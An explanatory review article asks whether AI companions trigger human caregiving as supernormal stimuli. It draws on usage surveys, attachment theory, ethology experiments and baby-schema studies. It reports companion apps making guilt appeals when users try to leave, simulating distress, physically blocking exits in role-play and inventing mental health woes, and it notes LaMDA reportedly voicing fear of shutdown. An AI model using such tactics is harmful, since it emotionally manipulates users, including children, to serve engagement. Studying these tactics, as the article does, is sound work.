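# AI companions as supernormal stimuli for human caregiving

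## The claim that AI companions trigger parental care

AI companions are AI systems that keep people company in an ongoing relationship, and some present themselves as needing their users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, 2026), gives an example of the guilt appeals that companion apps make when a user tries to leave: "I exist solely for you, remember?" After that reply, closing the app looks more like walking out on someone who has nobody else.

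People feel an urge to protect and look after infants, and they extend it to pets and toys. The claim is that AI companions trigger the same urge. A stronger version of the claim is that AI companions are a supernormal stimulus for human care, meaning an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a greater response than the natural one. If that is right, a company could keep users spending time and money on its product by making it seem needy, and some of the care that would have gone to people or animals might go to software.

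### Who has an AI companion

De Freitas reserves the term "AI companion" for conversational systems built for ongoing, emotionally meaningful relationships, such as the apps Replika and Character.AI. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The wider definition is more useful here because many people find company in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also covers robots, virtual pets and talking toys, such as Curio's stuffed animals, which use a language model to talk to children as young as three.

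Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. According to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven social or personal purposes. One of the seven is amusement, which two thirds of this group chose, so the figure includes many people who wouldn't say they have a companion. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. 31% considered their AI a friend, or roughly 8% of all adult internet users. Most of this use is on general-purpose products. In the group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters.

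The specialised apps nonetheless have many users. De Freitas lists more than 660 million users for the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million users for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. These counts are not strictly comparable, since only the Character.AI figure is explicitly for active users.

Estimates for teenagers vary even more. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives much lower figures for specific uses. In its autumn 2025 survey, 16% of American teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November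 2026), quoting the news site 404 Media, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world. A third of them said they had an AI companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

The most popular chatbots require users to be 13 or older, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Among teenagers, 47% use AI in their free time at least weekly. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 37% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, but only 5% of all those surveyed would take such a problem to a chatbot first.

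### Seeking comfort and giving it

Nearly all of these figures describe what people get from AI. Psychologists who study close relationships distinguish this from what people give. The distinction comes from attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and the adults who raise them. The attachment system motivates people to seek protection and comfort from others when they are distressed, and the caregiving system motivates them to protect and comfort others who seem vulnerable or distressed. When a baby cries and a parent picks it up, the attachment system drives the baby's behaviour and the caregiving system drives the parent's. Adults have both systems and move between them in a marriage or a friendship.

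In the Elon University survey, 51% of companion users agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset. One respondent described lying down exhausted at the end of the day and finding the AI "a comforting companion". These are examples of attachment, because the person is in distress and the AI provides relief.

Knox and colleagues reproduce, in edited form, a Reddit post from about 2022 that illustrates the caregiving side. Its writer, a Replika user, called the AI a program that reacts in realistic ways, but had also realised that its existence depended on their conversations, and felt negligent for having created it without thinking of this. The writer feared that if the conversations stopped, the AI would "curl up in a ball in the corner of her virtual space forever", or the company would erase her. The worry was for the AI rather than the writer's own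 comfort, and it made the app harder to use. The writer had stayed away from it for about a day.

Most public discussion of AI companions is about attachment, such as whether lonely people come to depend on chatbots, whether the comfort is real, and whether it takes the place of friends. De Freitas calls the caregiving side "largely overlooked", and Elon University's survey questions support this. They ask whether AI gives support, understands the user, offers good advice or cares about the user's well-being, but hardly touch on whether the user cares about the AI's. One respondent raised the matter unprompted and rejected the idea, saying that AI gains no self-worth from how a person feels about it and that giving to others is an important part of real relationships. AI seems not to have triggered the caregiving system in that user, at least.

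Looking after a child is the standard example of caregiving, but people also comfort partners, friends and strangers. A user who reassures a jealous chatbot boyfriend is giving care, but not much like a parent. The word "parental" therefore applies most literally to toys and avatars with infant-like features, and more loosely to a text chatbot that plays an adult.

### A weak form and a strong form

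Writing on this subject often combines two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that AI companions can trigger the caregiving system. The strong claim is that they trigger it more than its natural recipients do, whether infants, other people or animals. Clear cases of users caring for an AI would be strong evidence for the weak claim, but supporting the strong claim requires measuring the same kind of response, in the same way, towards an AI and towards a baby, a friend or a dog.

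Knox and colleagues make the weak form of the claim. They list a "propensity to engender protectiveness" among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions, meaning that a companion's expressions of vulnerability, fear, suffering or need may trigger protective instincts in its users. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot deserved protection. The chatbot had reportedly expressed fear of being turned off. Lemoine looked for a lawyer to represent it, disclosed proprietary information while campaigning for its rights, and lost his job. The case does not show that he would have done less for a human being, and Knox and colleagues do not suggest that it does. They present their causal account as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

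The most quotable advocate of the strong form is the education researcher Punya Mishra, who wrote a series of blog essays about it in 2025. In *Irresistible by Design*, Mishra called generative AI chatbots "perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet created". Mishra argues that evolved responses to food, sex and status already misfire when people meet exaggerated versions of the natural cues, and that chatbots now do to sociability what processed food did to appetite. They offer unconditional approval, endless patience and perfect attention without the friction of a real relationship, and they adjust to each user as they go. *Engineered for Attachment* (Mishra and Warr, 2025) repeated the claim a few weeks later without the "perhaps".

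However, approval, patience and attention are all things that the user receives. Mishra's supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated friend or comforter, and it acts on the attachment system. Oddly, the essay's opening example is a parent, a bird that ignores its own eggs in favour of a giant plaster one. Mishra comes closest to a human equivalent when quoting a news report that Character.AI's characters sometimes disclose "made-up mental health woes". Mishra treats such disclosures as a way of building closeness. They may well be, but a friend who confides an illness is also asking to be looked after. The strong form of the claim needs a comparison between the pull of these products and that of a person. The essays rely on an ethics article about Character.AI and on press investigations, which are evidence of how the products behave but not of how their pull compares with a person's.

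De Freitas focuses on caregiving and asserts both the weak and strong forms of the claim, with different degrees of support. The weak form is a mechanism, caregiving capture, in which an app keeps users engaged by simulating distress that makes them feel they must look after it. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need. De Freitas expects these two deterrents to interact, so that a plea should work better on a user who is already attached. In the strong form, De Freitas predicts that AI companions, given their combination of features, should draw responses from both systems "with unusual force".

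For attachment, De Freitas argues that an AI companion can answer back, unlike a celebrity, can put its understanding into words, unlike a pet, and is never asleep or critical, unlike a human friend. The argument for caregiving is weaker. De Freitas writes that AI companions "uniquely" engage the caregiving system, but the paper's own table of attachment targets also marks pets and humans as eliciting caregiving, and leaves only objects and celebrities unmarked. By that table, an AI companion is only equal to a dog or a child as an object of care. One could still argue that AI companions elicit more care than pets or people, for example because software can plead in words at any hour and adapt the plea to the listener, but that argument has to be made separately from the one about attachment.

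### The steps that the claim requires

Both forms depend on a chain of events that can break at several points. First, the AI has to display something that looks like need or helplessness, such as the farewell line quoted above, a frightened voice, or the large head and round cheeks of a toy. A statement or display that a machine is lonely, afraid, hurt or dependent is an expressed need, whatever the machine's real condition. Some tactics for keeping a user don't express need. De Freitas also quotes a companion app whose character grabs the user's wrist to stop them from leaving, a show of force that gives the user little reason to feel protective.

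The claim also requires that people respond to the signal when it comes from something that is neither a child nor an animal and, for most adult users, even when they know it is software. The Replika user's post suggests that people can, since the writer began by saying they knew the companion was software but worried anyway.

The user's response must also be care, which is hard to establish. A user who stays for another ten minutes after a plea may be comforting the AI, but may also be enjoying the conversation, curious, polite, or irritated enough to argue. These motives can't be identified from time spent in the app. Better signs of care are guilt about leaving, worry about how the AI fares alone, and attempts to reassure it. De Freitas urges researchers to measure the attachment and caregiving systems separately because seeking comfort from an AI and feeling responsible for it may have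 different consequences.

Finally, a crying infant gets the milk, but when a companion app sends a pleading message, the identifiable benefit goes to the company. Knox and colleagues take no position on whether the system itself gets anything. De Freitas notes that consumer companion apps typically make their money from engagement, which gives companies a reason to activate users' caregiving system. Mishra and Warr add that companies can also use what people confide to refine the product. Users have some sense of the push for engagement, as 27% of companion users in the Elon University survey said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking.

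A company that profits from users' care may not have designed its companion to elicit it. Knox and colleagues point out that a designer may give a character fears just to make it believable, and that a system trained to maximise engagement may learn to express suffering without anyone asking for it. People can also respond with care when no one profits. Google had nothing to gain from Lemoine's concern for LaMDA and dismissed him over what he did about it. But a company that does profit has a reason to keep and strengthen the signals that hold users longest.

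## How exaggerated signals produce stronger responses

The term "supernormal stimulus" comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, and mainly from work that the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and the Austrian Konrad Lorenz began in the 1930s. They studied which parts of a situation an animal responds to, and found that inborn behaviour often depends on only a few of them.

Parental care is a good example. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) describes how a hen ignores a chick struggling under a glass dome, where she can see it but not hear it, but comes at once when she hears a distress call from behind a screen. The call is a releaser, a simple feature that sets off a particular behaviour. Lorenz used the word more strictly, for structures and movements that evolved only to send such signals.

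Several releasers usually act together, and their effects add up. If one is weak or missing, another can make up for it, and the animal's motivation also adds to the total. Releasers can also conflict. Tinbergen recounts Lorenz's observation that a duck may rush to save a duckling of another species when it calls, then kill it on seeing the wrong markings. The duck responds to a signal rather than to a particular individual, so anything that produces the signal can receive care, at least until another signal interferes.

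### Gull chicks and model beaks

Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Tinbergen showed model gull heads to chicks and counted their pecks. He varied the patch's colour and position, and left it off some models. The experiment is famous for showing that chicks prefer red.

In Tinbergen's first report, from 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues point out in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). Tinbergen later attributed this to his method, because the chicks had seen the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment. According to a news account reposted on the blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he was open about the correction at first but had stopped mentioning it by the time of *The Study of Instinct* (1951)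 and *The Herring Gull's World* (1953).

Ten Cate's team ran both versions with replicas of the original models. When they showed the model with the red patch more often than the others, it did not come first, because the chicks lost interest in the model they saw most. When they showed every model equally often, it came first, and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen had guessed correctly, but readers of the two books could not have known that the data had been corrected. *Nature* ran its news story under the headline "Classical behavioural studies flawed", which the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes. The headline is a fair criticism of how Tinbergen reported the work, but a rather harsh judgment of his conclusion.

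The supernormal stimulus in this research is a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip. A preference for red is not itself supernormal, since real parents have a red patch. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked faster at the rod than at an accurate three-dimensional model of a parent's head, but they did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested it in a closely related species, using 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. They pecked at the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds and at a card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. The rod therefore drew about 27% more pecks than a flat card model, which, unlike a living parent, does not move, call or produce food.

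To find out which features mattered, Ross-Smith took the ordinary card head and added one property of the rod at a time. Another 22 chicks saw all the versions.

| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 |

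The stripes had the largest effect, followed by the colour, while length and thinness added almost nothing. The four separate gains total about 11 pecks, close to the rod's full advantage of 10.5, as expected if the effects of releasers add up. The advantage was much smaller in a companion experiment with 22 more chicks, where the ordinary head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

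No gull has white stripes on its bill, so the rod's stripes also need explaining. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the stripes worked by adding contrast. They also suggested that the rod resembles a parent's bill seen from below, where the red patch looks long and narrow, but Ross-Smith's chicks pecked no more at a model of that view than at an ordinary profile. Chicks may instead take the rod for food, since worms can be thin, reddish and ringed. Ross-Smith found that chicks chose food items with some of the rod's features, and cites an earlier study in which chicks called to model heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking vigorously at rods. If so, the rod may be a supernormal version of a worm rather than of a parent. Researchers can't tell from the number of pecks whether a chick is begging or feeding. Time spent in a companion app has the same limitation, because a user may be there out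 of care or curiosity.

Enlarging the red spot is a clearer case of exaggeration because it alters a feature the parent already has. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill* reports that even natural variation in the spot's size strongly affected how hard chicks begged. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the spot on one member of breeding pairs of yellow-legged gulls, and their partners doubled their feeding effort. The exaggerated signal increased parental care, although it came from the other parent rather than the young.

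### Oversized eggs

Tinbergen's other well-known example is the oystercatcher, a wading bird that usually lays about three eggs. *The Study of Instinct* describes an experiment in which oystercatchers could choose between their own egg, a larger herring gull's egg and an artificial egg much larger than either. They usually tried to sit on the largest. They also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three. The giant plaster egg in Mishra's essay on chatbots comes from the same type of experiment.

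When a bird picks an egg it can hardly cover over two eggs of other kinds, that one choice doesn't isolate what the bird is responding to. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends took up this problem with gulls in the 1950s and 1960s. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how he decorated about two hundred dummy eggs with different patterns, made others that were glass, square or giant, and took them to a gull colony to find out what makes a gull roll an egg back into its nest. In dummy-egg tests generally, birds tended to prefer eggs larger and more boldly marked than their own.

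Changing the wrong feature can spoil the effect. Herring gulls will sit on eggs of many colours, but Tinbergen found that they throw red objects out of the nest. When a gull was given a red wooden egg of normal shape, it repeatedly began to sit down and then pecked at the egg, because the shape triggered sitting and the colour triggered pecking.

### Why exaggeration can work

One explanation comes from experiments on learning. An experimenter rewards an animal for responding to light of one wavelength but not to light of a nearby wavelength. When the animal later sees a range of colours, it often responds most strongly to a new one, slightly beyond the rewarded colour and further from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* illustrates it with a caricature of Richard Nixon, which looks more like him than his own face does because the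 artist exaggerates whatever distinguishes that face from the average man's.

A simple model treats the response as the difference between two bell curves. The first represents the pull of the rewarded value and the second the inhibition around the unrewarded one:

response = exp(−(x−a)²/2s²) − w·exp(−(x−b)²/2s²)

Here x is the value of the new stimulus, such as its size or colour, a is the rewarded value and b the unrewarded one. The width s sets how far each effect spreads to similar stimuli, and w is the strength of the inhibition relative to the pull. Take a = 0, b = −1, s = 1 and w = 0.5. At the rewarded value, x = 0, the pull is at its maximum of 1, but the inhibition centred on −1 subtracts 0.303, so the response is 0.697. At x = 0.29, the pull has dropped slightly, to 0.959, but the inhibition has dropped more, to 0.218. The response peaks here at 0.741, about 6% higher than at x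 = 0.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any animal, but the shape of the curve shows that the gain is small and soon disappears. The response is back to its level at 0 by x = 0.6, and is 23% below it at x = 1. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) likewise defines peak shift as a directional but limited preference for unusual stimuli. The shift also depends on the unrewarded stimulus being similar to the rewarded one. When the unrewarded value is moved out to −3, the peak shifts by less than 0.02.

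Making the gull rod thicker also increased pecking only up to a point. In Ross-Smith's tests, chicks pecked 13.3 times at a rod 1 mm wide, 18.6 times at 3 mm and 15.7 times at 12 mm.

Strictly defined, however, peak shift requires training, and the incubator chicks had none before they encountered the rod. The rival explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection can only adjust an animal's responses to things its ancestors encountered. A bird that neglected its eggs for small round pebbles would leave fewer young, but a preference for impossibly large eggs did ancestral oystercatchers no harm because no such eggs existed. The preference could stay hidden until an experimenter presented an oversized plaster egg. Ross-Smith describes simulations with simple neural networks in which preferences for exaggerated signals arise as by-products with no function of their own.

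An inherited preference may also have evolved for a different purpose, such as finding food. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman tested the chicks of laughing gulls, which have no markings on their bills, with cardboard heads modelled on Tinbergen's. According to Ross-Smith, Hailman found that the chicks pecked at the red spot on a model herring gull as well as at the tip of its bill. They can't have inherited this as a response to a spot on their own parents' bills, so the attraction to red may be older than the herring gull's spot.

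Researchers disagree about how different the two explanations are. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed how animals respond to new stimuli and found no difference in principle between the biases that psychologists call peak shift and those that ethologists call supernormal. But similar biases can still be either learned or inherited. A learned bias should depend on the individual's experience, while an inherited one should appear at first contact with the stimulus, as it did in the gull chicks.

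### Cuckoos and their foster parents

Experimenters made the rods and giant eggs, but some animals exploit parental care with signals of their own. A female common cuckoo lays in the nest of another species. Her chick gets rid of the other eggs or nestlings and, because it is much larger, needs about as much food as the whole brood it displaced. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest gets this much food with calls that stimulate the foster parents as strongly as a whole brood of warblers does.

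An ordinary nestling that begs harder takes food from brothers and sisters who share its genes, so it has reason to hold back. A cuckoo has no relatives in the nest, so it loses less by exaggerating.

Whether the cuckoo chick's call counts as supernormal depends on the comparison. It is far more effective than the call of a single warbler chick, but only as effective as the calls of a full brood. By the second comparison, it looks more like a good imitation.

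Exaggerated begging can work on birds that the parasite doesn't normally use as hosts. Recordings of shiny cowbirds, another parasite, made both house wrens and great tits feed their young more often, although great tits are not hosts of this cowbird. Tian and colleagues expected loud, insistent begging to work on any parent bird when they tested cuckoo calls on barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely parasitise.

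The researchers worked at a nature reserve in north-eastern China with 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023. Each nest held the swallows' own chicks, mostly 12 or 13 days old. The researchers fixed a speaker within 30 cm of the nest and filmed the parents to count how often each brought food during an hour of silence, an hour of begging calls from swallow chicks and an hour of calls from cuckoos that reed warblers had raised. In 2023 they added an hour of calls from a cuckoo that swallows had raised. The silent hour always came first and the others followed in random order.

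Male swallows fed their chicks less often when they heard either kind of cuckoo call than they did during silence or swallow calls. Females did so only for the calls of cuckoos from warbler nests. The researchers conclude that cuckoo begging has become tuned to the cuckoo's usual hosts and can reduce feeding by other species.

Some details of the set-up weaken the test. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow ones, and all the calls from a swallow-raised cuckoo came from one bird, which was older than the chicks in the nests and recorded on a mobile phone. Extra swallow calls did not significantly change how often females fed either, so the speaker may not have sounded convincingly like hungry chicks. Still, neither sex showed the predicted increase. An exaggerated signal may need to fit the particular receiver, and success with one species does not reliably predict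 success with another.

### What counts as supernormal

Three tests for a supernormal stimulus follow from these experiments. First, the receiver must already have a natural response, such as pecking at a parent's bill or sitting on an egg. Second, the artificial stimulus must draw more of that response than the natural one does, on the same measure and from receivers in a similar state. Third, the increase must come from exaggerating a feature that affects the response, which an experimenter can check by changing only that feature.

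The oystercatcher's egg does well on all three tests, although Baerends's method of varying one feature at a time gives better evidence on the third than a choice between whole eggs. The gull rod passes the first test. It also passes the second in most experiments, though these compared it with lifeless heads rather than a living parent. Its stripes make its result on the third doubtful. In barn swallows, the cuckoo's call fails the second test outright.

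The condition about similar states matters because, as Tinbergen warned, an animal with a strong unsatisfied drive may respond to almost anything. He mentions a captive robin that mated with a dead companion. The robin's threshold had dropped so far that a very poor substitute was enough, so its response doesn't make the corpse a supernormal mate. A lonely person's affection for a machine could have the same explanation, so a fair comparison would need to offer the same person both the machine and a human being or an animal.

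Mimicry also differs from supernormality. A mimic copies a natural signal well enough to draw the natural response, and it can exploit the receiver thoroughly without exceeding the original. A recording of a real baby's cry might bring an adult into the room, but it would be supernormal only if some exaggerated feature of the sound made it bring people more reliably than the baby does.

Popularity is even weaker evidence. Millions of people may use a product because it is cheap, always available or heavily advertised, so the user counts for companion apps in the previous section provide very little evidence on the second test and none on the third.

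### The extension to people

The Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett makes the fullest case for applying the idea to humans in the 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. Barrett argues that human instincts evolved to draw attention to things that were once scarce, but manufacturers now supply these things in exaggerated form. In an essay for The Scientist, Barrett lists sugary drinks, French fries, stuffed animals with huge eyes and "diatribes about menacing enemies" as examples. She describes supernormal stimuli as a driving force behind obesity, addiction to television and video games, and the wars of the past century, and calls the concept ethology's most valuable contribution to understanding modern civilisation.

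These examples vary widely in how well they fit. Sweet drinks are a plausible case because people already like ripe fruit, a drink can contain more sugar than fruit does, and an experimenter can vary the sugar and measure how much people want. Obesity is harder to explain this way because it also depends on price, habit and what is sold nearby. War fits much less well, since it isn't clear what natural stimulus a speech about enemies exaggerates, or what response one would measure to show that the speech has a stronger effect. An explanation of why an instinct would misfire is a hypothesis about the cause, and Barrett's broadest claims still need a comparison of responses to natural and exaggerated stimuli, like the one Tinbergen made with eggs.

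In 2006, Costa and Corazza compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and similar age, and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips in the portraits. They then asked 42 art students to draw themselves, once with a mirror and once from memory, and both times the students drew their eyes and lips larger and rounder than they really were. These findings show how artists tend to depict faces, but not that viewers respond more strongly to the result or that the enlarged features are the reason.

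Researchers have made that comparison directly in studies of physical attraction. In a cross-cultural study, Doyle and Pazhoohi found that people rated surgically augmented breasts as more attractive than natural ones. This result meets the second test for at least one human response, as measured by ratings. But the preference held regardless of breast size, so size, the most obvious exaggerated feature, does not explain it, and it is still unclear whether the third test is met.

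The idea is therefore reasonable for humans and has some direct support, mostly from judgements of appearance. But those judgements measure attraction rather than care, and people risk nothing by giving a rating, whereas the oystercatcher left its own eggs uncovered. Among Barrett's examples, only the stuffed animal with huge eyes bears on caregiving. It is fairly easy to test because Lorenz had already proposed a list of infant features that trigger care in adults, and researchers can enlarge those features in a picture one at a time and measure what people do.

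## Infant features and the urge to care

Lorenz published his list in 1943 and called it the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema, meaning the set of infant-like features that people tend to find cute. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*, translate it from the German. It has seven entries:

- a relatively thick, large head
- a braincase that dominates the face, with a domed forehead
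- large, deep eyes below the middle of the skull
- short, thick limbs with large hands and feet
- a generally rounded body
- a soft, elastic surface, like the fat layer of a healthy child
- round, protruding cheeks

Lorenz later added clumsy movement. He thought these features produce a feeling, which he described with the German words for "pretty", "sweet" and "cute", and an urge to look after whatever has them, including a doll or an animal. Like other releasers, the features were supposed to add up. He wrote that young animals are cute only in proportion to the number and effectiveness of the features they have. His well-known drawing contrasts cute heads with less cute ones. One pair is a child and a man, but the others are all adult animals: a jerboa and a hare, a Pekingese and a hound, and a robin and a golden oriole.

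Lorenz compiled the list by eye, without measuring anything. Later researchers have taken many measurements, but mostly of faces. Four of the eight features (the limbs, the rounded body, the soft surface and the clumsy movement) are not facial, and most studies drop them. They usually add a small nose and mouth, which Lorenz drew but did not list. According to *That brachycephalic look*, a paper on short-muzzled dogs, people also judge cuteness by body shape, voice, skin texture and style of movement, though the face has the most influence. Omitting the non-facial features matters little for a photograph, but more for a soft toy or a wobbling robot.

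### Making a baby's face more infant-like

Early experiments used line drawings, which hardly resemble a real infant. Studies of photographs compared different babies, who also differed in hair, eye colour and symmetry. In 2009, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues avoided both problems in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* by altering photographs to show people more and less infant-like versions of the same baby.

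The researchers began with photographs of 40 infants aged 7 to 13 months, all with neutral expressions, and scaled every head to a length of 500 pixels. They then took six measurements of each face.

| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | More infant-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face width | 317.4 pixels | 14.0 | Wider |
| Forehead length, as % of the face below it | 130.8 | 10.8 | Higher |
| Eye width, as % of face width | 18.5 | 0.9 | Larger |
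| Nose length, as % of head length | 14.8 | 0.9 | Smaller |
| Nose width, as % of face width | 24.3 | 1.6 | Smaller |
| Mouth width, as % of face width | 28.4 | 2.1 | Smaller |

They converted each measurement to a z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (value − average) / standard deviation

A face's total score is the mean of its six z-scores, with a small nose or mouth counting as positive.

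Next, they used morphing software to make a "high" and a "low" version of 17 of the infants' faces. They altered only the features that needed it and kept each one within two standard deviations of the average so that the face would still look normal. For eye width, the upper limit is 20.3% of the face, so on a face of average width, an average eye could be widened from about 59 pixels to 64. The mean total score was 1.0 for the high versions, −1.1 for the low versions and 0 for the originals.

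The raters were students at Drexel University in Philadelphia, with an average age of 19. After exclusions, 62 rated how cute each of the 51 pictures was. Another 44 rated how much each infant made them want to take care of it. Both groups used a 5-point scale and had four seconds per picture.

On average, both ratings were highest for the high versions and lowest for the low ones. The paper gives no effect sizes, but its test statistics imply a partial eta squared of about 0.82 for cuteness and 0.66 for the wish to give care, where 1 would mean that the alterations explained all the variation in a student's average ratings of the three versions. These effects are very large, but they mostly reflect how consistently students ranked the versions rather than how far apart they rated them. The students also knew they would see each infant in several versions, which may have encouraged them to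 look for differences.

Men and women did not differ in how cute they found the faces, but they differed in how much they wanted to give care. The 25 women wanted to look after the high versions more than the originals, with a standardised difference of 0.94 (the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of raters). The difference for the 19 men was 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. Both sexes were clearly less willing to care for the low versions than for the originals, with standardised differences of 1.5 for women and 1.2 for men.

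### Adding infant features and taking them away

Making a baby look less infant-like weakened men's wish to care, but making it look more infant-like did not strengthen it. Two Dutch studies that used the same kind of manipulation on nine babies found a similar imbalance in women. *Mothers’ neural responses to infant faces* (Endendijk, Spencer and colleagues, 2018) tested 33 mothers of young children. *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces* (Bos, Spencer and Montoya, 2018) tested 23 women without children and used the ratings of 22 of them.

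| Average rating | Scale | Low version | Original | High version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuteness, Endendijk and colleagues | 0–9 | 4.75 | 5.82 | 5.81 |
| Willingness to care, Endendijk and colleagues | 0–9 | 5.07 | 5.88 | 5.79 |
| Cuteness, Bos and colleagues | 1–3 | 1.44 | 1.90 | 2.01 |

The mothers gave the high versions no advantage. The childless women gave them a small advantage, about a quarter the size of the penalty they gave the low versions. Ordinary babies may already be close to the most appealing proportions, which would leave little to gain from exaggeration. Alternatively, the low versions may simply have looked odd, since a separate group of raters judged them less typical. Neither explanation suggests that exaggerated infant features are a powerful supernormal stimulus.

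However, these manipulations were deliberately modest. Because of the limit of two standard deviations, each feature on its own, such as eye size, stayed within the range of real babies. But real babies tend to mix infant-like features with less infant-like ones, so the total scores of the 17 original faces had a standard deviation of only 0.3. A total of 1.0 is about three standard deviations above the average, and very few real babies can look so infant-like in all six respects at once. The high faces in the American experiment were therefore probably already at or beyond the edge of the natural range overall. In that experiment, the women's stated wish to care increased, as the second test for a supernormal stimulus requires, but the men's did not.

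The third test requires changing one feature at a time. In *Eye Size Affects Cuteness in Different Facial Expressions and Ages*, Yao, Dai and colleagues (2022) made the eyes 15% larger or smaller in photographs of five adults and five infants. They stopped at 15% because larger changes pushed the outer corners of the infants' eyes past the edge of the face. When their 24 participants, mostly men, chose between two versions of the same adult, they reliably preferred large and normal eyes to small ones. Their preference for large eyes over normal ones was not statistically reliable, although the researchers concluded from their two experiments together that large eyes were the cutest. Expression mattered much more than eye size for these adult faces, and smiling faces beat neutral ones at every eye size.

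None of these experiments tested a baby with eyes one and a half times or twice the normal size, but makers of toys, robots and avatars can make eyes as large as they like.

### Responses in the brain

People can easily adjust their ratings to what a researcher seems to want, so several groups have also measured brain activity. Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, showed the same 51 faces to 16 childless women in their twenties. The women rated cuteness while a scanner tracked blood oxygen in their brains, an indirect sign of neural activity. The signal in the nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in anticipating reward, rose with the amount of baby schema. It was higher for the high versions than for the originals, but the originals and the low versions did not differ reliably. The Dutch ratings showed nearly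 the reverse pattern, with most of the difference between the low versions and the originals.

The researchers went too far in concluding that they had a neurobiological explanation for "why we feel the urge to care for anything that resembles a baby". The women in the scanner rated only cuteness, so the study did not measure their urge to care. The nucleus accumbens belongs to a larger structure that is also active when people cooperate or give to charity, and activity there cannot identify the particular thing a person wants.

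Two later studies of mothers found no such difference. Endendijk and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp and found that faces with high and low baby schema produced much the same response at every stage they examined. In Endendijk, Smit and colleagues (2020), *What a cute baby!*, 23 mothers viewed faces in a scanner. The faces activated many brain regions, but the amount of baby schema did not affect the response. The researchers suggest that mothers may respond to all babies, cute or not, which would make sense if the response evolved to keep infants alive.

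But parenthood can't be the whole explanation, because the women Bos and colleagues scanned had no children, and they too showed no stronger reward response to the high versions. Their amygdala, a region that reacts to anything striking or unusual, responded more to the low versions. All of these studies have weaknesses. Scalp electrodes are poor at picking up activity in deep regions such as the nucleus accumbens, and the study that used them averaged only about nine pictures per version. Bos and colleagues scanned each woman twice, once after a dose of the hormone oxytocin. More recently, PsyPost described a study in which women smiled more and had stronger neural responses when they saw babies with more pronounced infant features. The imaging evidence is mixed, and the reward finding, from 16 women, needs a larger replication.

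In both Dutch scanning studies, however, women who described themselves as more nurturing had stronger responses to infant faces in the putamen, another region involved in reward. Among the childless women, the correlation was 0.60 without oxytocin, and it held for the low, original and high versions of the faces. More nurturing women seem to respond more to babies in general, regardless of how infant-like the face is.

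### Children looking at babies, dogs and cats

*Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues, 2014) applied the same alterations to photographs of people, dogs and cats, both adult and young. In the first experiment, 50 British children aged 3 to 6 saw the high and low versions of a face side by side for six seconds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The children looked longer at the high versions, and the effect was similar for all three species.

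The effect was small, with a partial eta squared of about 0.10, and it came mainly from the adult faces. With babies, puppies and kittens, the children showed no preference for either version. The researchers could not rule out that the children looked longer at baby-faced adults because the faces were strange rather than cute.

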